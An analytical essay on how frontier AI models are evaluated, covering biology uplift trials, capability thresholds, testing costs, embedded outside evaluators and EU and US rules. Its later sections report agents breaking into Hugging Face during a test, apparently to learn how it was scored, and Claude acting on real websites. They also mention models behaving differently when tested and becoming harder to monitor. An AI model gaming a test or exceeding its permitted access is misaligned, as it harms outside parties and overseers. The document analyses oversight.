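*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on a computer instead of in a laboratory. Novices with AI had an accuracy of over 17%, compared with about 5% for those without it, and their odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The two groups scored about the same only on a set of long written answers about virology.

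Biologists and experienced forecasters also overestimated how many novices would succeed. Before the laboratory trial's results were known, they predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The table compares this forecast with the other evidence about novices.

| Evidence | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's trial on paper, average score | 25% | 63% | 2.5 |
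| Computer tasks, accuracy | 5% | 17% | 3.4 |
| Forecast for the laboratory trial | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Laboratory trial, core tasks completed | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The rows cover different measures and different models, so their ratios are not strictly comparable. The laboratory interval excludes a ratio of 3.4 but not one of 2.3 or 2.5. Still, all the cheaper methods suggested that AI would help novices a lot, and the experts expected about five times as many successes with AI as actually occurred. This is probably because a novice can copy a correct answer onto a screen but has to learn by practice how to work with cells and equipment. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

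For a developer deciding whether to add safeguards, a test that exaggerates the risk is less dangerous than one that understates it, because it leads to unnecessary filters rather than a missed threat. But one comparison in which the cheaper test exaggerated the risk cannot show that cheaper tests always will. A future model that could watch a beginner through a camera and correct mistakes might improve the beginner's laboratory work far more than we would expect from the model's scores on written questions.

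### Results that arrive after the next model

Hong and colleagues published their results on 18 February 2026, six months after the last session and nearly nine months after Anthropic activated ASL-3. OpenAI released GPT-5 and Anthropic released Opus 4.1 while the trial was still running, and Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 by the time the paper appeared.

The trial therefore had no value for the decision about Opus 4, however well it measured that model's effect. It is worth more as a check on the cheaper tests. If researchers repeated it every year or two, developers could learn how much a given rise in test scores adds to success in the laboratory, and use that to estimate the effect of models that no trial has covered. With only one trial of this size, they have little evidence for such estimates.

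Later judgments suggest that the 2025 precaution was early rather than needless. In its *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1, the lower threshold. By then the company had used the safeguards for more than a year.

### Asking the staff about AI research

Another threshold concerns AI research. If a model could do the work of a laboratory's researchers, AI might improve so fast that models reached the other thresholds before developers had safeguards ready. A proper trial would have to compare a whole company's progress with and without its models, which no company is likely to try.

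For Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic instead surveyed 16 of its employees. None thought that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better tools. If each employee spent half an hour on the survey, it took one working day of staff time in total. The employees had also used the model on real research, which few outsiders could do.

A survey like this is still weak evidence. The employees may own shares in the company, and their colleagues want to release the model. People also misjudge how AI affects their own work. In a 2025 trial by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them 20% faster.

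Anthropic admitted in the same month that ruling out this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work, although its policy required such a report only for a model over the threshold. The report was another precaution, and much cheaper than filters, because it took staff time but did not slow the model down or turn away customers.

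Anthropic has since redefined the threshold. A model now crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress in AI. In the policy's example, better algorithms and more computing normally multiply the effective scale of AI systems by 9 in a year, so a doubled rate would multiply it by 81, which is two years' progress in one.

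This version can at least be compared with a measurement. Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews each new model's safety documents, made that comparison for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a METR estimate from a few days earlier that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as 3 times. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz strongly disagreed.

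The estimate is inconclusive because faster research inside one company may not produce an equal increase in AI progress. Anthropic warns in its policy that doubling researchers' productivity is not the same as doubling progress. But if 1.9 is the best guess and 3 is possible, the true figure could easily be above 2. In May 2025, this much doubt about biology was enough for Anthropic to act as though Opus 4 had reached the threshold.

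### Mythos 5.2 and the higher biology threshold

Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5.2 was below CB-2, the threshold for help with new weapons. Novices cannot test for this kind of help, so the company had teams of experts work on two scenarios with the model. In the results Mowshowitz quotes, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no team's report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overrated the novelty of small changes to existing work.

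Mowshowitz agreed with the judgment because the model was only moderately better than the last one. But he wanted to know what result would have changed Anthropic's decision, and he doubted that the method would detect a sudden large improvement in advance. Someone may eventually find a way around the models' usual failures, and the next exercise could then come too late.

His doubt seems justified. An exercise like this measures what a few teams achieved in two working days with the tools they had, while an attacker might have months and a better technique. The results were also mixed, because the estimated time saved nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, and the published results include no rule for combining the two.

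*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes that developers set warning levels in advance as a partial remedy. With a single threshold at the end of the scale, a developer can cite any missing ability as a reason to say that a model has not crossed it. Warning levels would require the developer to respond to partial evidence by doing more, or explain why not. For example, Anthropic could have promised to commission an outside review if the estimated saving passed 12 days, and to delay release if any report scored 5 out of 10. Mythos 5.2 would then have triggered the review but not the delay. Both thresholds are invented, and choosing real ones would still take judgment.

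Anthropic has sometimes changed a threshold shortly before applying it. It revised the definition of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before releasing Fable 5. The company said the new wording fits the danger better. That may well be true, but the change makes results for successive models harder to compare.

A different test result would also change only part of what Anthropic does. If a model crosses CB-2, the company plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of the model and to advise governments on how to detect the most worrying threats. It recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security at that point, but does not promise to adopt it alone. Anthropic therefore has less reason to pay for a better test than it would if crossing CB-2 meant stopping a release.

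### Who makes the decision

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the leadership decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer had the final decision on Opus 4. Under version 2.2 of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, they decided whether a model had reached a threshold after staff had written a report on its abilities. The officer was Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, whose appointment to the role Anthropic announced in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* in October 2024. Anthropic announced no transfer of this decision in its summaries of later versions.

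The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who have no financial stake in Anthropic and elect some of its directors. Since April 2026, the trust has been able to request an outside review of the company's Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of its models, and the reviewers need its approval. The trustees can use these powers to challenge the evidence for a model's release, but not to stop the release.

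Google DeepMind's framework leaves approval to the company's internal governance bodies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which seven outside experts graded nine companies, found it unclear which of these bodies could halt a release without executives' agreement. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, recommended that Google DeepMind appoint an executive risk officer. It also criticized the companies' frameworks for sometimes lacking "clear decision authority".

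At OpenAI it is clear enough who decides, but those people also have the most to gain from a release. The institute wants OpenAI to remove the leadership's power to override the advisory group. Governments can also intervene. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its release.

The companies have a reasonable case for keeping some discretion. In its policy, Microsoft defends stating thresholds in words instead of numbers because the science of measuring these risks is still young, and the laboratory trial supports that view. If a developer had promised in 2025 to add safeguards whenever novices became three times as accurate on computer tasks, it would have relied on a measure that is apparently a poor guide to laboratory work.

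Anthropic also argues that if one developer paused while its competitors went ahead, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. It would prefer independent bodies to judge the safety arguments of all the leading developers. The institute's reviewers were not persuaded, and said that the retreat from earlier promises to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

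A company might refuse to promise a pause because of competition, but that is no reason for the same executives to decide both whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether to release it. A developer could leave the first decision to a safety officer whom the chief executive cannot overrule. The chief executive could still release the model, but would have to do so despite any finding that it was dangerous.

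## Who pays for independent testing of frontier models and who sets its limits

A safety officer whom the chief executive cannot overrule would still work for the company. An outside evaluator would be more independent, but would need money to run the tests and the developer's permission to use the model if it is unreleased. Money is a serious obstacle for universities and small organisations, but permission to use an unreleased model is harder to get.

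### What a test run costs

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, and can process hundreds of thousands of word fragments. Agents therefore cost far more to test than chatbots that answer a question once. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks, ranging from fixing software to handling airline bookings. Their 21,730 runs, each an attempt at one task, cost about $40,000, or just under $2 a run.

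One pass through the cheapest benchmark cost $13 on average, while the most expensive, a web browsing test called Online Mind2Web, cost over $450. Kapoor and colleagues did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on that test because they expected the run to cost about $20,000.

More expensive set-ups often scored no higher than cheaper ones. On one browsing test, a set-up that cost $1,577 scored 40%, while another that cost $171 scored 42%. In eight of the nine benchmarks, at least one cheaper set-up did as well as the most expensive one or better. Telling a model to reason for longer did not improve its accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

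A business choosing an agent can take the cheaper set-up, but a safety evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to pay to test it with several scaffolds (the software that gives a model tools and instructions). A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that it was tested with the wrong scaffold. On the browsing test, Claude models did better with one scaffold and OpenAI's models with another.

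Paying for testing gives early warning of abilities that many more people could soon afford to use. In a 2025 talk, *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, Ben Cottier estimated that the price of a given level of ability falls between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. At those rates, a task that costs $9,000 today would cost between $10 and $1,000 in a year. Cottier estimated that thorough and timely testing would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

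### Why one run is not enough

The best-known evidence for repeating tests comes from Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, who had agents deal with simulated customers of a shop and an airline. OpenAI's GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks in a single attempt. Its score fell to about 25% when it had to succeed eight times out of eight. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs of a task, the estimated chance that k runs will all succeed is

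C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The evaluator averages this over all the tasks. If every task had the same 61% chance of success, the figure for eight runs would be 0.61⁸, or about 2%. The much higher 25% means that GPT-4o could do some of the tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

A shop wants an agent that succeeds every time, but a criminal may need only one success. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of breaking into a computer. An evaluator who tests it once will probably miss the danger, yet in eight independent attempts the agent has an 83% chance of getting in at least once.

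Repeating each task also makes the average score more precise. On a 50-task benchmark, luck can move the score of an agent that averages 60% by up to about 14 percentage points in either direction. Running each task eight times reduces this to about 5 points.

Models much newer than GPT-4o are still inconsistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. All of them often succeeded on one run and failed on another, and larger models were frequently less consistent than smaller ones. However, repeating a test does not correct errors in its tasks. Rabanser and colleagues dropped 24 of *τ-bench*'s 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in them.

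*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* calculates that running everything in the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* eight times would cost about $320,000. That is less than 1% of the $50 million to $100 million it gives for training a leading model, so a developer could easily afford it, but a university group usually could not. For the leaderboard, Kapoor and colleagues relied on support from charities and Princeton University, and OpenAI let them use its models for free. They have since paused tests of new models to work on reliability, choosing to measure fewer models better on a limited budget.

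### Why agent tests are hard to shorten

Evaluators have found ways to run static tests, in which a model answers fixed questions once, with much less computing. *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes a tournament that tests every model roughly, then tests only those near the top more thoroughly. This method cut computing by a factor of up to 200 and kept the rankings nearly unchanged.

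Agent benchmarks offer less to cut, because they have dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and each task is a long run. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, kept only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents had passed. A task that everybody passes, or nobody does, cannot show which agent is better. In statistical terms, a task with pass rate p carries information in proportion to

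p(1 − p)

which is 0.25 when half the agents pass and 0.09 when a tenth do. This filter removed 44 to 70% of the tasks, making the benchmarks 1.8 to 3.3 times smaller. (*AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* rounds this up to between 2 and 3.5 times.)

The shortened tests preserved rankings much better than scores. Even on unfamiliar scaffolds, the best selection methods put about 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. But predictions of the full score explained 90% of the variation in the easiest comparison and only 54% in the hardest. Ndzomga advises against using the shortened tests to measure an agent's absolute ability, and recommends a full run after any large jump in performance.

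Both warnings apply to safety testing. A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, so knowing that the model ranks third does not help much. Developers also most need the test result when a model's capabilities have jumped sharply. The saving is real for public leaderboards, but a laboratory deciding whether to add safeguards should expect to pay for the full test.

### The developer rations time and access

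Even a well-funded evaluator may have too little access to a model before release to spend its testing budget. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, reports that some testers now get days instead of weeks with a new model. Several testing groups often share one connection to it, with a cap on usage.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the cap is 1,000 runs a day and four groups share it equally for five days. Each group gets 1,250 runs. Repeating a 300-task benchmark eight times takes 2,400 runs. At $2 a run, that would cost only $4,800, but a group could not finish it in the five days.

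Short tests also tend to understate what a model can do, because evaluators need time to find the instructions and tools that get its best performance. METR raised this problem in 2025 after testing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR expected more effort would have produced higher scores. OpenAI rejected the suggestion that it was compromising safety.

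Some evidence supports OpenAI, which told the Future of Life Institute in *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside testers had received early versions of o3 as well as the final release candidates. The testers included the American and British government institutes, METR and Apollo Research, a company that tests whether models deceive people. OpenAI adds in *Strengthening safety with external testing* that outside laboratories apply their own methods. But testing an early version doesn't make up for a short test of the final one, since a model can change a good deal between the two.

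Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing periods are short and access is limited because developers let evaluators in voluntarily, and "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator who publishes a harsh report may worry about not being invited back. No one has measured how often this worry changes a report, and doing so would be very hard.

### Buying unpublished flaws or using the open internet

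Chris Canal runs EquiStamp, which builds and runs AI tests. Somebody asked the company for a harder version of a popular hacking benchmark, in which models would have to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Canal told Axios that to do this responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with 20 flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million, three to six times as much as the leaderboard with all its repeats.

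A leading AI company dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet at no cost.

Testing a model for free on the open internet would be a worse test than using purchased software flaws. With purchased flaws, the evaluator knows what there is to find and can let the model search a closed copy of the software. On the open internet, if the model finds nothing, the evaluator can't tell whether it failed or there was nothing to find. If it does find a weakness, the weakness is in someone else's system, and that system's owner bears a risk they never agreed to so that the developer can save money.

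The purchase may still not be worth the money, because it would fund a market that also supplies hostile governments, and the flaws would lose their value for testing once someone published or repaired them. An evaluator could plant new flaws in its own copy of a program for much less. Planted flaws may be easier to find than real ones, but I would try them before spending a million dollars.

### When testing causes the harm

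In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety test that Hugging Face had no part in deciding to run. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the break-in, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored.

In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The suspension protects outsiders but makes the evaluations less realistic, because customers will use the same models online.

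The cost of a test should include the harm it is expected to cause. In the invented example of the expert panel, buying the panel on even odds left society $0.18 million better off on average. Suppose the panel's experiments also add a 1% chance of an accident that costs other people $20 million. The expected harm is $0.2 million, more than the panel's average gain, so the panel is no longer worth buying. A developer that bears none of the accident's cost would leave it out of the calculation.

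These incidents have also changed the argument about when outsiders should test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It also points out that many dangers depend on a developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model, and that models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Apollo hopes to do this work itself and so has an interest in the conclusion, but it seems right that a test just before release comes too late for harm that happens earlier.

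Chan thinks earlier testing would help, as would better monitoring and stronger barriers between the model and the internet. But earlier testing would not remove the danger, because in Chan's view it is hard to securely contain something much smarter than the people who built it.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise. Anthropic admitted a team from METR in October. The team had six members, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (which studies the internal workings of models) in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

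The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with Transluce's at OpenAI. Dmytro Syzov (2026) reported METR's terms for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, and Transluce's come from its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk staff have | A handful of models, selected internal tests and records of past runs |
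| What the company provides | Laptops, office space and tools | Computing, devices and workspace, but no fee |
| What the company can remove from a report | Set categories, such as customer data and details of model design | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator can say about the limits | Whether it thinks a removal was justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

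Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Transluce has editorial control over its own reports, but it may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI also approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce's first project with OpenAI lasts six weeks from early December, and they intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

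In a larger project, described in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will look at training, testing and internal use. OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work, but can ask its assessors to delay publication.

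OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes it as much more restrictive than "employee level" access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable to that. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators and notes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to admit them. A White House accord on superintelligence asked for less than Altman had offered. OpenAI says the programme meets its commitments under that accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible.

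### What the companies keep back

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explains that some information about its safety work could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Outside evaluators can read this material and publish their conclusions without publishing all of it. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

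METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes an estimate that AI had sped up research inside the company about 1.9 times. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR wrote that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this assessment, which is a much broader right than the set categories in the table. The table and the assessment may describe different agreements.

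Anthropic's reason is good, because publishing its research methods could speed up the progress METR was trying to measure. But a company that only wanted to protect its lead would give the same reason, and a reader cannot tell which motive applies. METR did list the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outside expert might have reached a different estimate from the same material.

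Gyges (2026) argues more broadly in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to the people it assesses, and has no power that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for accountants would treat such ties as a conflict of interest.

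The objection about power seems correct. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but a bank cannot dismiss those examiners. But Gyges gives too little weight to what evaluators can find and publish. Earlier in 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, with permission, and found several new weaknesses. METR's 1.9 estimate also gave Mowshowitz grounds to dispute one of Anthropic's threshold decisions. Neither result forced Anthropic to do anything, but without METR, outsiders would have had to rely on Anthropic's own account.

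Access alone does not make a finding reliable. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that expertise and repeatable tests also matter, EconoTimes reported. A second team cannot easily repeat work that depends on one company's private records. Having two evaluators answer the same question separately would cost about twice as much, but it would show how much the answer depends on the evaluator.

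### Public money for testing

A government evaluator could read what a company withholds from the public and would not need to please the company. The main one in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two years.

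IFP estimated that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the government's AI Action Plan assigns it, or $26 million for a minimal version. The president requested $27 million for CAISI for the 2027 fiscal year, which began in October 2026. That would nearly double CAISI's funds but pay for little more than the minimal version. IFP also noted that officials had prepared the request before the release of Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5, which were much better at hacking than earlier models.

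Staff account for most of the $84 million. IFP allowed about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads, and set computing at 8% of the cost of staff and overheads, or roughly $5.7 million. That is enough to run the $320,000 leaderboard about 18 times. Cheaper benchmarks would therefore save CAISI relatively little. IFP consulted leading evaluation organisations, which might gain from a larger government programme, but it also compared its staffing figures with those of similar institutes.

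The British AI Security Institute is much better funded than CAISI for the size of its country. IFP calculated that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation to match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget. That is more than 50 times CAISI's 2026 funding and about ten times what IFP recommended.

CAISI needs developers' agreement to test models whose inner workings they keep private, so more money alone would not give it access. The European Commission, by contrast, has had legal powers to evaluate models since August 2026. According to IFP, even the US agency that protects power grids and other critical infrastructure from hackers still did not have access to Mythos weeks after Anthropic released it.

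## How EU and US rules set the amount of evaluation

A regulator that can examine a model still needs a rule for how much testing the developer must do. Lawmakers can set a numerical threshold above which a fuller analysis is required. They can set a standard such as "state of the art" or "proportionate", which somebody then has to interpret. Or they can let the developer write its own plan and require it to publish and follow that plan. US budget officials chose a numerical threshold for federal regulations in 2003. The European Union relies mainly on a standard for the most advanced AI models, while California and New York have passed laws built around the developer's own plan.

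### A billion-dollar threshold

Circular A-4 is the US Office of Management and Budget's guide to weighing the costs and benefits of a federal regulation. OMB (2003) presented it as a refinement of a 1996 "best practices" document. It applies to economically significant rules, generally those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year (Graham, 2004, *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*).

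For a rule above $1 billion a year, the agency must also analyse uncertainty formally. It assigns probabilities to a range of values for each uncertain input, draws from those ranges thousands of times, and reports how likely each level of costs and benefits is. For a smaller rule, repeating the calculation with a high and a low figure may be enough. Center for Effective Government's *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making* objects that the budget office never explained this "seemingly arbitrary" threshold.

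The complaint has some force, because the threshold measures how much is at stake, not whether the analysis could change the decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that one rule costs $2 billion a year and brings benefits of between $10 billion and $80 billion. The agency should adopt it whatever the analysis shows, yet the circular requires the analysis. Another rule costs $300 million a year and is equally likely to bring benefits of $100 million or $600 million. Finding out in advance which it would be is worth $100 million a year on average, because the agency could drop the rule if the benefits were only $100 million. But this rule falls below the threshold, so the circular doesn't require the analysis. The threshold does have the advantage that an agency can't escape it by arguing that its rule is a special case, although the agency produces the estimate that determines which side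 of the threshold the rule falls on.

The best-known elicitation for this kind of analysis is the Environmental Protection Agency's study of deaths from fine particles. Avoided deaths can make up as much as 90% of the dollar benefits the agency estimates for its air pollution rules. The EPA had mostly based its uncertainty estimates on the statistical error in published studies, which leaves out doubts about the studies themselves, such as whether another pollutant caused some of the deaths. In 2006 it published the judgments of twelve experts, who each gave a probability distribution for how much the death rate would fall if the air became cleaner. Their central estimates tended to be higher than the agency's, and their ranges were wider. The EPA showed the twelve distributions side by side instead of combining them, so it left readers to decide whether to weight the experts equally or by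 performance.

Even at $2 million, the top of the EPA's range for its own elicitations, such a study costs 0.2% of the annual effects of the smallest rule above the threshold, and the agency can reuse the results. It is harder to say what the study changed. If a rule's benefits exceed its costs under all twelve experts' estimates, the agency would have adopted the rule without asking them.

The budget office revised the circular in November 2023. Hay and Xie's *Circular A-4* (2023) compares a 91-page draft of the revision with the original and lists the treatment of uncertainty among the subjects with new guidance. The Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* records that President Trump revoked the executive order that had started the revision. In January 2025 he directed the office to reinstate the 2003 version. That version's $1 billion threshold has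 never been adjusted for inflation, so the smallest rules it covers now are little more than half as large, in real terms, as the smallest it covered in 2003.

### What the EU's Code requires

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", such as help with weapons, large cyberattacks or a loss of human control. The Act does not specify how much evaluation is enough. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) give one answer in the safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Developers may sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act, though following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Those that do not sign must show compliance another way.

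Coverage still depends on a numerical threshold, because the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs who led the drafting say they wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. They warn that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and want the Commission to update it.

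Companies that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk. The glossary defines best practice as what the developers of such models accept as best, and the state of the art as something beyond that. Because there are so few companies, the standard depends heavily on what they already do. A regulator will struggle to show that any of them does too little if they all use inexpensive tests, but once one starts running large human trials, the rest may have to explain why they don't. The Code also makes scrutiny proportionate to the risk, which gives a developer grounds to argue for less.

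The table summarises what the Code requires for a full evaluation. A developer carries one out before release, and again if its reasons for considering the model safe have seriously weakened. Between full evaluations, the developer can run lighter automated tests.

| | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Quality | Valid results that hold outside the test and that others can reproduce |
| Drawing out abilities | At least as much skill as the people likely to misuse the model |
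| Staff | Qualified people, for example with a relevant doctorate or three years' experience |
| Access | What the test needs, including, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards |
| Time | Enough for the risk and method; for most, at least 20 business days is appropriate |
| Resources | Computing for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineers to fix faults |
| Outsiders | Qualified independent evaluators with adequate time, access and resources |

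The 20 business days are an example rather than a fixed minimum, but outside testers can cite that figure when a developer allows them only a few days.

An earlier draft of the Code was more prescriptive. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a lobbying paper, objected to a commitment to spend a fixed percentage of engineering hours, arguing that this would lock in current methods instead of encouraging companies to automate them. It also objected to giving outside evaluators set resources and "non-restrictive" access, which it said went far beyond existing practice. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped all numerical performance indicators and said not to expect them in the final version. The final Code sets no percentage of engineering hours but requires adequate resources for outside evaluators.

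### Who decides when outsiders are unnecessary

A developer can do without outside evaluators in two situations. One is when it has looked early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This condition is sensible because a shortage of evaluators would otherwise make a model look safer.

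The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks, apart from small increases that do not materially raise the risk, and the developer must not know of any other difference that would. This avoids needlessly repeating the evaluation for a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. But a model that scores no higher on quick benchmarks could still be more dangerous with better tools.

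The reference model must normally have been through the full assessment. However, a model that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 also qualifies, as long as there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. A later model can therefore be exempt from outside evaluation on the basis of a reference model that may never have had one. This loophole matters less every year, because a new leading model will easily outscore anything from early 2025.

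The developer decides whether either exception applies. It must justify the decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report is due by the day the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days if it believes the developer is acting in good faith. In that case, the developer must send an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable but can omit the justification for skipping outside evaluators, so the AI Office may not see that justification until three weeks after the public starts using the model.

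The office gets an unredacted report, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and it can ask for more. But the developer of a "similarly safe" model doesn't have to publish even a summary of the report, so independent researchers might never learn that the developer used the exception. If the reference model later turns out not to be safe, the developer has six months to find another reference model or complete the assessment it skipped.

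### The Commission's first use of its powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from developers, evaluate their models itself, and have models restricted or withdrawn from sale. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their evaluation and safety duties. OpenAI and Anthropic then faced closer scrutiny because their agents had hacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face in July, during tests over the summer. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the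 AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said in October that the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models.

By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

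On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. Even if it opens proceedings in December, five months will have passed since the break-in, and Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 in that time.

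### Whether the Act covers tests before release

Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, describes what may be a good legal defence for the companies. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A "provider" is somebody who places a model on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time. On this reading, the duty to evaluate a model and report serious incidents begins only at release, but the agents escaped during internal tests.

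Bloomberg's sources said instead that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The Code gives this view some support, since its signatories recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

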